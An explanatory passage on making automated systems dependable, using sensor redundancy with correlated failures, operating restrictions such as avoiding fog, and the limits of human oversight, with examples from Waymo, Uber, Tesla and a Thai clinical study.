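Waymo's record suggests that a system can be dependable even if its recognition model doesn't work in every condition. One safeguard is to add a second kind of sensor. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as dense fog, both fail about once in 200 cases. Sensors that fail for different reasons therefore help much more than duplicates. The software also has to use the sensor data well. Uber's car hit the pedestrian even though its radar and lidar had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact.

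Radar might have helped in the nine Tesla crashes, since glare doesn't affect it as it does a camera, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. NHTSA has asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that radar improves safety, but it doesn't show whether radar would have helped in any of these crashes.

Operators can also restrict where and when a system works. For example, a system that makes errors on 1% of trips in clear weather and 20% in fog, with fog on 5% of trips, would have an overall error rate of 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%). If the operator cancelled every trip in fog, the rate would fall to 1%, although the system's recognition would not have improved. If the operator detected fog in time to cancel only half of the foggy trips, the rate would be about 1.5%. How well a restriction works depends on how reliably the system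 or its operator can tell when to apply it, which is what NHTSA is investigating at Tesla. California's ban is simpler to apply, because a car can easily tell whether it is on a freeway.

Human oversight can work well in a clinic and poorly in a car, because it depends on how much time the person has and how often they have something to do. In the Thai study, specialists read every photograph and could take as long as they needed. Uber's operator had to watch a car that usually drove well and be ready to act within seconds. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency" and regards long distraction as a typical effect. As a driving system improves, its driver has fewer errors to catch and may watch less closely.
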